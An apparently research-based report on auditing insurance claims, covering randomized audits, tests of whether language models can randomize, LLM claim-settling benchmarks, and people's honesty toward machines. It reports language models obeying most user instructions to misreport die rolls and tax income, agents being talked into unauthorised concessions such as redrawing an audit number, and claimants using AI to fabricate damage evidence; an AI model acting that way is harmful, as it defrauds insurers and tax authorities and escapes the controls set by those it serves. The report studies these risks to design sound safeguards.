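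When total monitoring was high, workers who did not know how it was divided tended to play safe, as ambiguity aversion predicts. When it was low, they tended to take more chances than if they had known. Given this behaviour, supervisors did best to reveal the division, and they did so about 70% of the time. Because workers always knew the total, the experiment is better evidence about hiding which claims are likely to be audited than about hiding the overall rate. It suggests that an insurer with few audits should be especially wary of relying on secrecy.

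### Inspections on known dates

Insurers could also audit on a predictable schedule, for instance by checking each customer once a year. For some kinds of inspection this is the better policy. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study a regulator who inspects a firm whose quality is sometimes high and sometimes low. Effort makes high quality more likely, and the firm profits from its reputation, which each inspection updates. The regulator commits to a policy in advance and wants the firm to always make an effort.

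If the regulator's main concern is effort, inspections should come at random, with the same risk at every moment. On a fixed schedule, the firm has least reason to work just after an inspection. The regulator has to make the interval short enough to motivate it even then, so the incentive is stronger than necessary for the rest of the interval. By the paper's formulas, if effort costs the firm half of the most it could be worth, and the benefit of today's effort fades at a continuous rate of 50% a year, a fixed schedule needs an inspection about every 1.4 years, while random inspections can be two years apart on average.

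If the regulator mainly wants information, scheduled reviews are better, because an inspection soon after the last one would reveal little new. When both aims matter, the best policy may combine the two. The regulator leaves a recently inspected firm alone for a fixed period, inspects it with some probability when that period ends, and after that inspects at random, with a chance of inspection that stays constant over time. Varas and colleagues point out that a regulator with many firms can do this by keeping two lists, one of firms still in their grace period and one of firms that may be inspected at any time.

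Known inspection dates can also be cheaper than random ones when an inspection uncovers any slacking since the last one and slacking makes the job last longer. A founder who diverts an investor's money delays any breakthrough, so the project will probably still be running when the inspector arrives, and a fixed date deters him effectively. A guard who neglects a power plant may cause an accident long before a distant inspection, so that inspection hardly deters him and random visits work better. Random visits also work better if people can cover up past slacking by working hard just before an inspection.

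Insurance claims meet few of the conditions that favour auditing on known dates. A false claim takes minutes to make, and the opportunist chooses when to file it. An audit of one claim normally reveals nothing about earlier ones, so if the insurer audited only in the first week of each month, an opportunist would file in the second. A grace period after an audit would be dangerous, though customers might welcome it. If the insurer promised not to audit anyone twice in a year, an opportunist whose genuine claim had just passed an audit could invent a loss of 1,000 without risking another.

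Repair shops fit the theory more closely, because a shop deals with the insurer all year and its books record its work. A scheduled review of those books could supplement random checks of invoices, as long as the shop cannot alter the books beforehand. An insurer that wants to measure how much fraud it misses also has a reason to do so regularly. It can sample claims on the first of every month without anyone knowing in advance which ones will be chosen.

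### Whether a language model can make the draw

If a language model handles the claims, the simplest way to audit half of them at random would be to tell the model to do so in its prompt. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether models can follow such an instruction and whether they randomise sensibly when they have to choose the probabilities themselves.

The second test used a version of matching pennies, a game in which two players choose at the same moment. One player, Row, generally wants the choices to match, and the other, Column, wants them to differ. The table shows the prizes, with Row's first.

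| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set k at 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, because any other mixture would give Column something to exploit. Column plays Left with probability 1/k. As in the audit game without commitment, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs, and a player who just goes for the larger prize becomes predictable.

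Foster tested three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Foster calls the commercial ones frontier models, but they are small and not their makers' strongest. Each decision took place in a new conversation, and the prizes were hypothetical. Foster used 12 versions of every prompt, varying the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which they appeared.

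When the models reasoned before answering, they hardly randomized. With k at 8, they played Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% of people who did so in an earlier experiment. With k at 2, they chose Top and Bottom about half the time each, but only because they nearly always picked the action listed first in the prompt, and Foster had listed each action first equally often. A claims handler that audits 50% of claims could likewise be following a simple rule rather than choosing at random.

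In a sample of replies that Foster read, all 16 from Gemma and all 12 from Qwen worked out the correct equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Stating the probability didn't help much. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster told the models to choose one letter with a given probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter the rest of the time. When the probabilities were unequal, the models almost always chose the letter with the higher probability. Haiku and Gemini did so every time, and Luna in all but 6 of 960 replies. At even odds, they chose the letter named first in the instruction between 51% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. Gemini's 51% was an average of 35% when that letter came first in the list of options and 67% when it came second.

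If models treated claims the same way, a model told to audit a third of claims for 500 would audit almost none of them, and a model told to audit three quarters of claims for 3,000 would audit them all. Opportunists could then avoid nearly all audits by filing for 500.

Showing the models their previous choices brought the averages closer to even odds but made most of them alternate too often. Over ten decisions at even odds, five of the six models switched letters 80% to 99% of the time, and all 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Someone who knew that such a model had just audited a claim could file a false one next with little risk of an audit. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, did not solve the problem either. In the models where Foster could adjust it, a higher temperature pushed choices in the game towards even odds whether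 or not even odds were right.

Foster fixed most of the problem by giving the models an external tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, which they could choose whether to use. In the stated-probability task they used it almost every time, and their errors fell to roughly what chance alone would produce. In the game, Foster used half of each model's replies to find an opponent's best action and the other half to measure how much the opponent would gain from it, compared with equilibrium play.

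| Model | Average error in stated probabilities, without tool | With tool | Opponent's extra gain in the game, without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 points | 2.7 points | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 points | 3.0 points | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 points | 0.9 points | 24.1% | 11.1% |
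| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 points | 1.4 points | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 points | 1.0 points | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, an opponent's gain against Haiku or Luna was too small to distinguish from zero, but the other four models remained exploitable. One reason is that some of them ignored the tool when the prize was large. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when k was 2 but in only 7% when k was 4 or 8. Nemotron used it nearly every time but still chose poor probabilities, playing Left as Column in 31% of replies when the equilibrium probability was 12.5%. Foster concludes that when someone knows the right probabilities, prescribing them and supplying the random number is more direct than leaving the strategy to the model.

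The models in the study were not handling claims, and no real opponent was trying to learn their habits. Stronger models might also do better, but a year earlier, *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found the same weakness in several of the larger models of that time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time, they answered "0" almost every time. An insurer has little reason to wait for a model that can randomize well, because an ordinary random number generator already can.

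### A procedure for the draw

The insurer can keep the draw out of the model's hands entirely.

1. Write the audit probability for each kind of claim into the policy, a little above the deterrence probability, and store it in ordinary code instead of the model's prompt.
2. When a claimant first reports a loss, and before the model discusses it with her, have a separate program draw one random number between 0 and 1. Keep the number where the model can neither read nor replace it.
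3. Select the claim for audit if the number is below the claim's probability. New evidence may raise that probability during the conversation, but nothing the claimant says may lower it.
4. Tell the model and the claimant the result only after she has confirmed her final statement.
5. Log the number, the probability, the version of the policy, the times of the draw and the decision, and the result of any audit.

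The order of these steps matters because people can talk customer-service agents into unauthorised concessions, as *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) found. A model that controlled the draw could make such a concession without openly breaking the policy, by agreeing to draw a second time and using whichever number favoured the claimant. The chance of an audit would then fall from 50% to 25%, and a false claim for 1,000 would be worth 500 on average. A model that doesn't know the number can't reveal or bargain over it.

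Fixing the number early still lets the insurer use what it learns later. Suppose the number is 0.62. At an initial audit probability of 0.5, the insurer would not audit the claim. If the claimant then changes her story and the policy raises the probability to 0.75, the insurer would audit the claim with the same number. The model can report that the story has changed, but the code determines how that affects the audit probability.

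A reviewer can see from the log which audits are missing, but the insurer could still cheat by discarding numbers it didn't like and drawing again. To prevent this, the reviewer could run the generator and release one number for each reported loss. Nobody should be able to calculate the numbers in advance, so a formula based on the claim number or the time of filing would not work.

Independent draws will produce more audits in some weeks than in others, and a manager may want to even out the work by auditing exactly five of every ten claims. That would bring back the pattern in Gemma's choices. Once the insurer had audited five of the first seven claims, it would not audit the next three, and a repair shop that submits many claims might notice. Letting audits queue for a few days in a busy week is better than changing the odds.

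## Dividing claims between the model and human adjusters

Once ordinary code draws the claims to audit, the insurer still has to decide who reads each claim, talks to the claimant and settles the payment. Software does this more cheaply than adjusters, but adjusters may judge some claims more accurately, and claimants may be more honest with them. Another argument for keeping some adjusters is strategic, since a claimant who might meet a person with discretion may reveal more than one who faces only a fixed rule.

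### How accurately models settle claims

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tests language models on 3,780 invented claims in car, property and health insurance, each presented as a complete written file. For each claim, the model first answers an average of 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer told the truth when she bought the policy. It then makes three broader judgments: whether the contract and the claimant are eligible, what happened and what caused it, and whether the policy covers the loss. Finally, it decides whether to pay and how much. The table shows how often six models were right.

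| Model | Whether to pay | Whether to pay, and how much | Event and causation | Every yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.1% | 69.7% | 73.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.5% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.6% | 64.9% | 73.5% | 26.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.2% | 64.3% | 71.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.2% | 47.5% | 70.9% | 15.0% |

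Of the three broader judgments, every model was weakest on event and causation. Four human claims experts, who worked through about a tenth of the material without seeing the answers, were strongest on it. They got it right 97.6% of the time, and were right about whether to pay in 96.8% of cases. The comparison favors the experts because they could consult the detailed rules throughout, while the models were given each rule only for the question about it and made their broader judgments from the claim file alone.

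A low error rate per question can still leave an error in most claims. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 95.5% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. If its errors fell at random, it would answer all 23 correctly in about 35% of claims, which is close to its actual rate. In 48% of claims it answered at least one question wrong and still reached the right decision. A reviewer who checks only decisions would miss these errors, and the reasons the model gives the claimant could be wrong even when the payment is right.

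If people have time to review only one step, event and causation is probably the best choice. Errors about the event or its cause accompanied about 425 of GPT-5.6-Sol's roughly 750 wrong decisions, while eligibility errors accompanied about 176. Eligibility errors were less common, but the final decision was wrong in 63% of the cases that had one, compared with 42% of the cases with an error about the event or its cause.

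The benchmark also tests whether a model revises its judgment when a fact in the file is changed. Where one of the broader judgments should have changed, models that had got the original right got the new version wrong in 29% to 40% of cases. This is worrying for audits, because an audit does no good if the model doesn't act on the result. If a model in the running example failed to act on 30% of the audits that exposed a lie, the insurer would have to audit 71% of claims instead of 50%. It would be safer for a person or a fixed piece of code to act on audit results.

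These scores don't show how well a model can spot a liar. The files are complete and consistent, whereas real claimants leave things out and contradict themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol also wrote the files, though accuracy changed by no more than 1.1 percentage points when another model wrote them. Several of the six models are their makers' small or fast versions, and better models will raise the scores. Accuracy also depends on the kind of claim. Kimi-K2.6 made the right payout decision in 87% of car claims but only 70% of medical ones, so an insurer should test its own model on each kind separately.

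One cautious way to divide the work is to let the model make a first suggestion. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a model on millions of past warranty claims to read a description of a fault and recommend what to do about it. The model handles only this initial step, to speed up the adjusters' decisions. This arrangement keeps a person responsible, but a busy adjuster may come to approve whatever the model suggests.

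### Lying to people and to machines

Accuracy matters for honest claims too, but human adjusters may also affect how many false claims people file. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 people, mostly students in Zurich, to toss a coin ten times and report the results, with 2 Swiss francs paid for each success. Participants tossed the coin in private, so nobody could catch a liar, and the researchers promised not to ask about the results. Some participants reported to a researcher by internet call or text chat. Others filled in an online form or answered an automated system that played recordings of the researchers' voices.

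Honest reports would average 50% successes. If participants report a share p as successes, and nobody lies to his own disadvantage, the share of failed tosses that they misreport is

2p − 1

| How participants reported | Reported successes | Failed tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Call with a person | 53.5% and 54.0% (two rounds) | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Recorded voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
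| Online form | 62.0% and 61.3% (two rounds) | 23.4% |

People therefore lied about three times as much on the form as on a call. The gap between calls and text chats was too small to distinguish from chance, so dealing with a person seems to matter more than hearing a voice. Participants were especially reluctant to report suspiciously high numbers to a person. Chance alone would give 5.5% of participants eight or more successes, but 8.4% of those who reported to a person claimed that many, as did 20.9% of those who reported to a machine.

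In a second experiment, participants chose between a call and the form. Those who had reported more successes in an earlier round were more likely to choose the form, by about 4 percentage points for each extra success. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could concentrate their audits on customers who avoid speaking to a person, but choosing the form would be a weak red flag. Someone who had reported ten successes instead of five was about 20 points more likely to choose it. If 70% of liars and 50% of honest claimants chose the form, the likelihood ratio would be 1.4, compared with 8.3 for a changed story in the earlier example. Liars could also avoid the flag by phoning, though they might then lie less.

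Other studies also find that people are less honest with machines, but findings differ on the remedy. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, found in four studies that customers behave less ethically towards AI and robots because they expect to feel less guilty. Giving the machine humanlike features reduced this effect, whereas the recorded human voice in Zurich made almost no difference.

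In *Would I lie to you?*, Biener and Waeber (2024) had participants report a private random draw to a chatbot or a person, and varied how strongly the other party signalled agency, roughly the capacity to think and act for itself. These signals made people more honest with a human but not with a chatbot. People were as honest on a plain online form as in a chat with a person. This contradicts the Zurich results, where the form did worst, and it isn't clear why. Maréchal and colleagues also mention two earlier comparisons of telephones and computers that found no significant difference, though those studies could not separate the effect of a person from that of speech.

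An insurer should therefore not assume that a friendly chatbot makes people more honest than a plain form, which is cheaper. It could assign customers to one or the other at random, audit a random sample from each group and compare the share of false claims.

### When the machine is the auditor

Nobody in these experiments risked getting caught, but *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) added checks and penalties. In the lab, 170 students each drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. Because 95 of the 100 cards were twos, the researchers could tell who was lying. One winner per session stood to receive €15 times the reported number. Either the experimenter or a computer then applied the same rules to the winner's report. Higher numbers were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. Some participants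 knew these rules, while others knew only that a person or a machine would decide.

| Who checked | Participants who lied | Participants who reported a 6 | Average overstatement among liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, known rules | 48% | 13% | 2.3 |
| Machine, known rules | 49% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Person, hidden rules | 40% | 21% | 3.1 |
| Machine, hidden rules | 58% | 47% | 3.7 |

Whether a machine or a person checked made little difference when participants knew the rules. Among participants who did not know them, liars told bigger lies when a machine checked, by about 0.75 standard deviations (a medium to large effect). But that comparison rests on only 39 liars, and the differences in how many people lied could easily be due to chance. The result gives some support to publishing the audit rate, especially when a machine does the auditing.

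However, lying was profitable in this experiment even for someone who understood the rules. A participant who reported a 2 as a 6 faced a 60% chance of a check and, if checked, a two-thirds chance of a penalty, or 40% overall. On average, lying would earn him €60 and telling the truth €30. The overall chance of a penalty would have had to reach 80% to remove the gain. The experiment shows how people treat human and machine auditors when audits are too weak to deter lying, but not whether any difference remains when audits are strong enough.

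### What more opportunists would cost

Suppose replacing adjusters with a chatbot triples the number of opportunists in the running example from 45 to 135. This is roughly the ratio between the form and the call in Zurich. The real change could be much smaller, since inventing a burglary is more serious than misreporting a coin toss. The table shows the yearly cost of audits and false claims.

| Insurer's policy | 45 opportunists | 135 opportunists |
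|---|---|---|
| Never audits | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Audits half of claims by a rule that every opportunist knows | 50,000 | 140,000 |
| Audits just under half of claims at random | about 30,000 | about 79,000 |
| Has no commitment, claims of 1,000 | 11,111 | 11,111 |
| Has no commitment, claims of 200 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Audits half of claims at random, and everyone believes it | 5,000 | 5,000 |

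The deterrence probability stays at 0.5, so an insurer that already deters opportunists loses nothing when there are more of them. Losses grow when audits are absent, too rare or easy to avoid. Without commitment, the number of false claims for 1,000 stays at about 11. Among claims for 200, lying is now common enough for audits to pay for themselves, but only once 100 false claims have arrived.

The insurer would, however, need capacity for 118 audits instead of 73, in case all the opportunists lied at once.

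Some insurers may be relying on claimants' guilt to deter fraud without realising it. Guilt works like the cost of faking evidence. If lying to an adjuster feels as bad to a claimant as losing 200, an audit probability of 0.4 deters him, but if he feels nothing when he lies to a machine, deterring him takes a probability of 0.5. An insurer that had found auditing 40% of claims to be enough could therefore see fraud rise after automating, even if its audits were just as frequent and thorough.

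### Claimants who let software lie for them

Claimants can also use AI. In *From Tools to Proxy Executors*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study shoppers who use generative AI to fabricate evidence of damage for refund claims, and how acting through AI affects their moral judgment.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people cheat more when they can delegate the cheating without spelling it out. In the first two studies, participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75% were honest if they had to write an explicit rule for what to report for each number, about 50% if they chose example data for it to learn from, and about 15% if they only set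 a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

Many claimants will instead give an assistant written instructions. In a further study, about a quarter of participants who did this said their instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the result for explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to. In a version about declaring income for tax, the difference was significant but small. On average, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and human agents to declare 85%.

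People obeyed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) obeyed about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. These models are now old, so current assistants may refuse more often. Warnings usually reduced obedience, and an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

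An insurer can't add a ban to a claimant's private assistant, but it controls what a valid claim must contain, so it could require the claimant to confirm personally what she lost, when, and how much it was worth. Someone who had told an assistant to get as much money as possible would then have to endorse a specific false statement. Köbis and colleagues did not test this remedy, but their results suggest that having to be explicit makes some people honest. A human adjuster may help less here, because a claimant who communicates only through software never has to face the adjuster.

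### The chance of meeting a person

Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, finds that full commitment can be a weakness when the decision-maker can rely only on what people tell her. The earlier sections treated commitment as an advantage, and software as a way to carry it out.

In his simplest example, an agent knows whether his own type is low or high and sends one of two messages, "low" or "high". The choice of message doesn't directly affect his payoff, and nobody can verify it. The decision-maker then chooses an action between 0 and 1, and the agent wants the highest action possible whatever his type. A decision-maker free to use her judgment would choose 1 if she were sure his type was high, 0 if she were sure it was low, and something in between if she were unsure.

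A fixed rule can't guarantee useful information here. If it rewards one message more than the other, everybody sends that message. If it rewards both equally, the agent has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and may as well choose at random. A person acting alone can't guarantee useful information either, because she will ignore the messages if they are random, and if she ignores them, they may as well be random. Iakovlev judges each arrangement by its worst equilibrium, in which neither the fixed rule nor the person does better than not asking the agent at all.

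Now suppose that a rule decides half of the cases and a person decides the other half, and that the agent doesn't know which he will meet. The rule chooses 0 after "low" and 1 after "high". If agents use both messages, the two must be equally attractive, so

½ × 0 + ½ × a(low) = ½ × 1 + ½ × a(high)

where a(low) and a(high) are the person's responses. Her response to "low" must therefore be higher than her response to "high" by exactly 1. Since she only chooses between 0 and 1, she must respond to "low" with 1 and to "high" with 0. She would do this only if she were certain that "low" came from high types and "high" from low types. The messages therefore reveal everything, but in reverse. Iakovlev calls this the "Socrates Effect".

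The reversal is only a matter of labels. If the rule rewarded "low" instead, the same reasoning would make the messages truthful. What matters is that the rule and the person reward opposite messages, so that neither message is better overall. The person's share of cases can also be tiny. If the rule decides a share χ of cases, the gap between its two responses must be

(1 − χ)/χ

which is 0.11 when the rule decides 90% of cases and about 0.01 when it decides 99%. With so small a gap, the rule gives up very little by rewarding the wrong message.

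The rule must still respond to the message it receives without making either message more attractive to send. In Iakovlev's example, a firm scores banks and wants to give high scores only to those with high standards. Banks dislike risk and value a score at its square root. Suppose 40% of banks have high standards. If a bank reports high standards, the firm can give it a one-third chance of the top score, 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. If it reports low standards, the firm can give it a certain score of 1/9. Banks value the two offers equally, so they gain nothing by lying, and honest reports raise the firm's payoff from 0.60 to 0.67. With only two types of bank, a small chance of human discretion can guarantee almost all of this gain.

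The guarantee is weaker with more types. In an example with three types of applicant for health insurance, the insurer's payoff is 0.21 if it asks nothing, 0.23 in the worst case with partial commitment, and 0.27 if it commits fully and applicants behave as it hopes. To guarantee 0.23, it should ask only a yes-or-no question, because a wider choice of answers gives applicants more ways to be unhelpful.

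### How far this applies to claims

Iakovlev calls the bank example an audit, but neither the firm nor anyone else in his main model checks anything. This is the biggest difference from insurance. A fixed rule fails in his model because it can't treat a liar differently from an honest person who sends the same message. An audit makes this possible, so in the running example, an insurer that fully commits to auditing just over half of claims, and has the capacity to do so, can guarantee honesty without human discretion.

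The model also assumes that sending a message takes no effort and carries no penalty, whereas a false claim takes some effort and may bring a fine. The guarantee excludes the case in which everybody sends the same message. Iakovlev says that his mechanisms can't eliminate this outcome, and defends setting it aside partly with evidence that people tend to avoid it. For an insurer it is a serious possibility, since people with no loss will want to sound exactly like people who have had one.

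The theory is most relevant to things that no audit can establish, such as how much a sprained neck hurts. Even there, it is awkward to apply, because reporting more pain impresses an adjuster, so the rule would have to reward the opposite message and pay slightly more to people who reported less. If the rule decided 99% of cases, its payments would barely vary with the pain reported, much like the payments recommended earlier for losses that are easy to fake. The adjuster must also draw the right conclusion from what claimants say, which is a lot to expect when adjusters disagree as widely as those in the noise audits.

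Iakovlev's result is therefore a modest reason to keep some human discretion over claims that depend on the claimant's word, and to tell claimants about it. An adjuster who only applies the model's rule would not provide that discretion, because claimants could respond to her as they would to the model.

### Which claims to give to people

The table gives a reasonable starting point, which an insurer should revise as it measures its own model.

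| Claim | Who handles it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outside record settles both the event and the amount | Model | There is little to judge and little to lie about |
| The cause is disputed, or the evidence conflicts | Model prepares the file, adjuster decides | Models are weakest on event and causation |
| The amount rests mainly on the claimant's word | Adjuster speaks to the claimant | Audits work badly, so honesty matters more |
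| The draw has selected the claim for audit | Investigator checks it, code holds the payment | Neither the model nor the adjuster should be able to waive the audit |

The amount at stake should also affect the choice. Suppose an adjuster's review costs 50 and cuts wrong payout decisions from 20% to 3%, roughly the gap between GPT-5.6-Sol and the experts. Each review prevents 0.17 wrong decisions on average, so it is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs more than about 300. If the true gap is only 5 percentage points, which is possible given the experts' advantages in the benchmark, that threshold rises to 1,000. The cost of a wrong decision should include the harm to a claimant whom the insurer wrongly refuses, as well as the insurer's own losses.

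Using people to encourage honesty is harder to justify for small claims. Suppose claims are for 200, the insurer never audits, and all 135 opportunists lie to a chatbot. If a call from an adjuster dissuaded only nine, it would save 1,800, or about 8 for each of the 226 remaining claims. That might pay for a very short call. If the call worked as well as in Zurich and dissuaded 90, it would be worth up to 124 per remaining claim. The insurer would have to run a trial to find out which figure is closer to the true value.

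The chance of an audit must be the same whether the model or a human adjuster handles the claim, because claimants can choose how to file. Switching from the app to the telephone should not lower that chance or trigger a new audit draw.

The insurer can use the model's confidence to send adjusters the hardest cases, but claimants may learn to avoid this review, as they can with a fraud score. The insurer should therefore also send adjusters a small random share of the claims with high model confidence. In the running example, reviewing one in twenty of the 100 honest claims would cost about 250 a year.

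## Limiting the harm to honest claimants

So far, audits in the running example have always found the truth. Real audits sometimes wrongly find that an honest claimant lied, for example, because a shop has lost its sales records or an investigator has confused two customers with the same name. Suppose this happens to 1% of the honest claimants the insurer audits. Each of them loses the payment of 1,000 and pays a fine of 1,000, a total loss of 2,000.

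### What mistakes cost honest claimants

With 50 audits a year, the insurer makes such a mistake about once every two years. A larger fine lets it audit less and so make fewer mistakes, but each mistake does more harm.

| Fine | Audits a year | Wrongful findings a year | Loss to each person | Average yearly loss to honest claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
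| 9,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The last column stays the same whatever the fine. To deter an opportunist, the chance of an audit multiplied by what he loses if caught must equal the payment t. An honest claimant faces the same chance of an audit and the same loss if it finds against her, but only a share α of audits wrongly do so. Her expected loss is therefore αt, or 10 per claim.

If audits also miss some liars and catch only a share d of them, the insurer has to audit more and her expected loss rises to

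αt / d

Investigators who are quicker to call a claim false usually raise both α and d. Suppose a tougher standard of proof for claimants raises the share of liars caught from 80% to 95%, but also raises wrongful findings from 1% to 5%. The insurer needs about 10 fewer audits a year and wrongly withholds about 2,000 more in payments, so it gains about 3,000. An insurer that looks only at its own costs would consider the change a success, even though honest claimants' yearly losses rise from 1,250 to about 5,260.

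Successful deterrence also makes each finding less trustworthy. Without commitment, the insurer in the example catches 5.6 liars a year and wrongly accuses 0.5 honest people, so about 8% of its findings are wrong. If it deters all but one opportunist, it catches an average of 0.5 liars a year and still wrongly accuses 0.5 honest people, so half of its findings are wrong. If it deters every opportunist, all of its findings are wrong.

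Whenever an investigator finds that a claimant lied, the insurer should therefore have a second investigator review the case without seeing the first one's conclusion. This costs little because there are so few such findings. If the second investigator repeated one in ten of the first one's mistakes, wrongful findings would fall from one every two years to one every twenty.

### Larger fines or more audits

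Honest claimants lose the same amount of money on average under either fine, but losing 4,000 is usually more than twice as bad as losing 2,000. For someone with wealth of 5,000 and the logarithmic utility used earlier, it is about 3.2 times as bad, so halving the number of mistakes does not make up for the larger loss. Raising the fine to 3,000 does reduce other harms, because it halves the number of accusations and audits. An accusation of lying is hurtful even when the fine is small, and every audit takes up an honest person's time.

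The insurer pays for the audits but does not bear the harm to honest claimants, so it wants the largest fine it can get.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse this conflict in their model of a firm that scores and audits applicants. Audits wrongly flag some honest applicants, and the firm cares about these mistakes only because they make its decisions less accurate. Among policies just strict enough to deter faking, the firm always prefers the harshest penalty allowed and the fewest audits. A social planner also counts the harm the penalty does to wrongly accused applicants. If this harm grows faster than the penalty, the planner may prefer a milder penalty and more audits.

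To apply this to the running example, write L for the total loss from a wrongful finding, and suppose the harm is L²/2,000. Losing 2,000 then counts as 2,000, but losing 4,000 counts as 8,000. The yearly cost of audits plus harm is

10,000,000/L + L/2

This is lowest when L is about 4,470, which means a fine of about 3,470 and an audit rate of 22%. A planner would accept a fine well above 1,000 here because audits use real resources. If 4% of audits of honest people went wrong instead of 1%, the best fine would fall to about 1,240 and the audit rate would rise to 45%.

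Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that when the temptation to cheat is greater, the planner should check more often rather than punish more harshly. In this version of the example, the best L for a claim of 2,000 stays at 4,470, but the insurer audits such claims twice as often.

Private insurers seldom set fines, but they can cancel a policy, report the claimant to a shared fraud database or refer her to the police. An AI claims handler can do all this automatically and at almost no cost to the insurer, which makes excessive penalties more likely. If the insurer had to compensate every wrongly accused claimant for the full harm, its interests would match the planner's. This works only if the mistakes are discovered, so claimants need a practical way to appeal. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti leave appeals out of their model.

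### Where to check, and when to stop

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti treat an audit as an expected penalty for faking, equal to the chance of a check multiplied by what a liar loses if caught. The liar also bears the cost of making the fake. Each item that a claimant can fake therefore has its own deterrence probability, which is lower if the item is costly to fake. Suppose the insurer in the example will accept any one of three items as proof that a claimant owned a stolen bicycle.

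| Proof of ownership | Cost of faking | Rate of checks that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 50% |
| Receipt | 100 | 45% |
| Shop's valuation | 300 | 35% |

If the insurer checks half of the photographs but no receipts, liars will send fake receipts, so the insurer has to set all three checking rates high enough at once. In the basic model, the chance of detection depends on which item a person fakes but not on how much he exaggerates. He therefore fakes only the item that is easiest to fake, taking the checks into account. If big fakes are easier to detect than small ones, he may do better to spread small exaggerations over several documents. A handler that examines each document separately could miss this.

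When people cannot switch between items, the insurer should put each additional check where it deters the most fraud by value, which may not be where the biggest lies are possible. Suppose 40 people could gain between 0 and 400 by faking photographs of broken phones, and 10 others could gain between 0 and 1,000 by faking receipts for jewellery, with the gains spread evenly in both groups. Anyone caught loses 2,000. Raising either rate of checks by one percentage point adds 20 to the expected cost of faking, which deters two people from faking photographs but only 0.2 from faking receipts. If both kinds of check cost the same, the insurer should start with photographs, unless preventing a fake receipt is worth more than ten times as much as preventing a fake photograph. Once it checks 20% of photographs, it has deterred all 40 people and should turn to receipts.

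It may be best to tolerate some lying if opportunists differ in how much they would lose if caught. A person without savings may be unable to pay a fine, so he risks only the payment. Suppose the losses of the 45 opportunists are spread evenly between 1,000 and 10,000, including the payment of 1,000. The cheapest single audit rate for all claims is about 59%, which deters all but three or four of the opportunists. Auditing every claim would deter the rest, but it would raise the total cost from about 7,500 to 10,000 and subject 41 more honest people to an audit.

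When opportunists are all alike, the best audit rate is the lowest one that deters them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove this for both accuracy and welfare, provided that deterring liars does more good than the wrongful findings do harm. Auditing more than that only leads to more wrongful findings against honest people, because the liars have already been deterred. At a high enough rate, honest people stop applying.

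Raising the audit rate in the running example from 50% to 80% would cost the insurer 3,000 and honest claimants another 600, without deterring anyone. The small safety margin recommended earlier is still sensible, because each percentage point above 50% costs only about 120 in total. But an insurer left to itself may choose too large a margin. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simulation of a more varied population, the firm audited more than was best for welfare, because it did not bear the harm from false accusations.

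### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how the system worked, based on a complaint by five claimants. MiDAS spread a person's total income for a quarter evenly over the weeks, so it could flag her for misreporting even if she had truthfully reported no income in some of those weeks.

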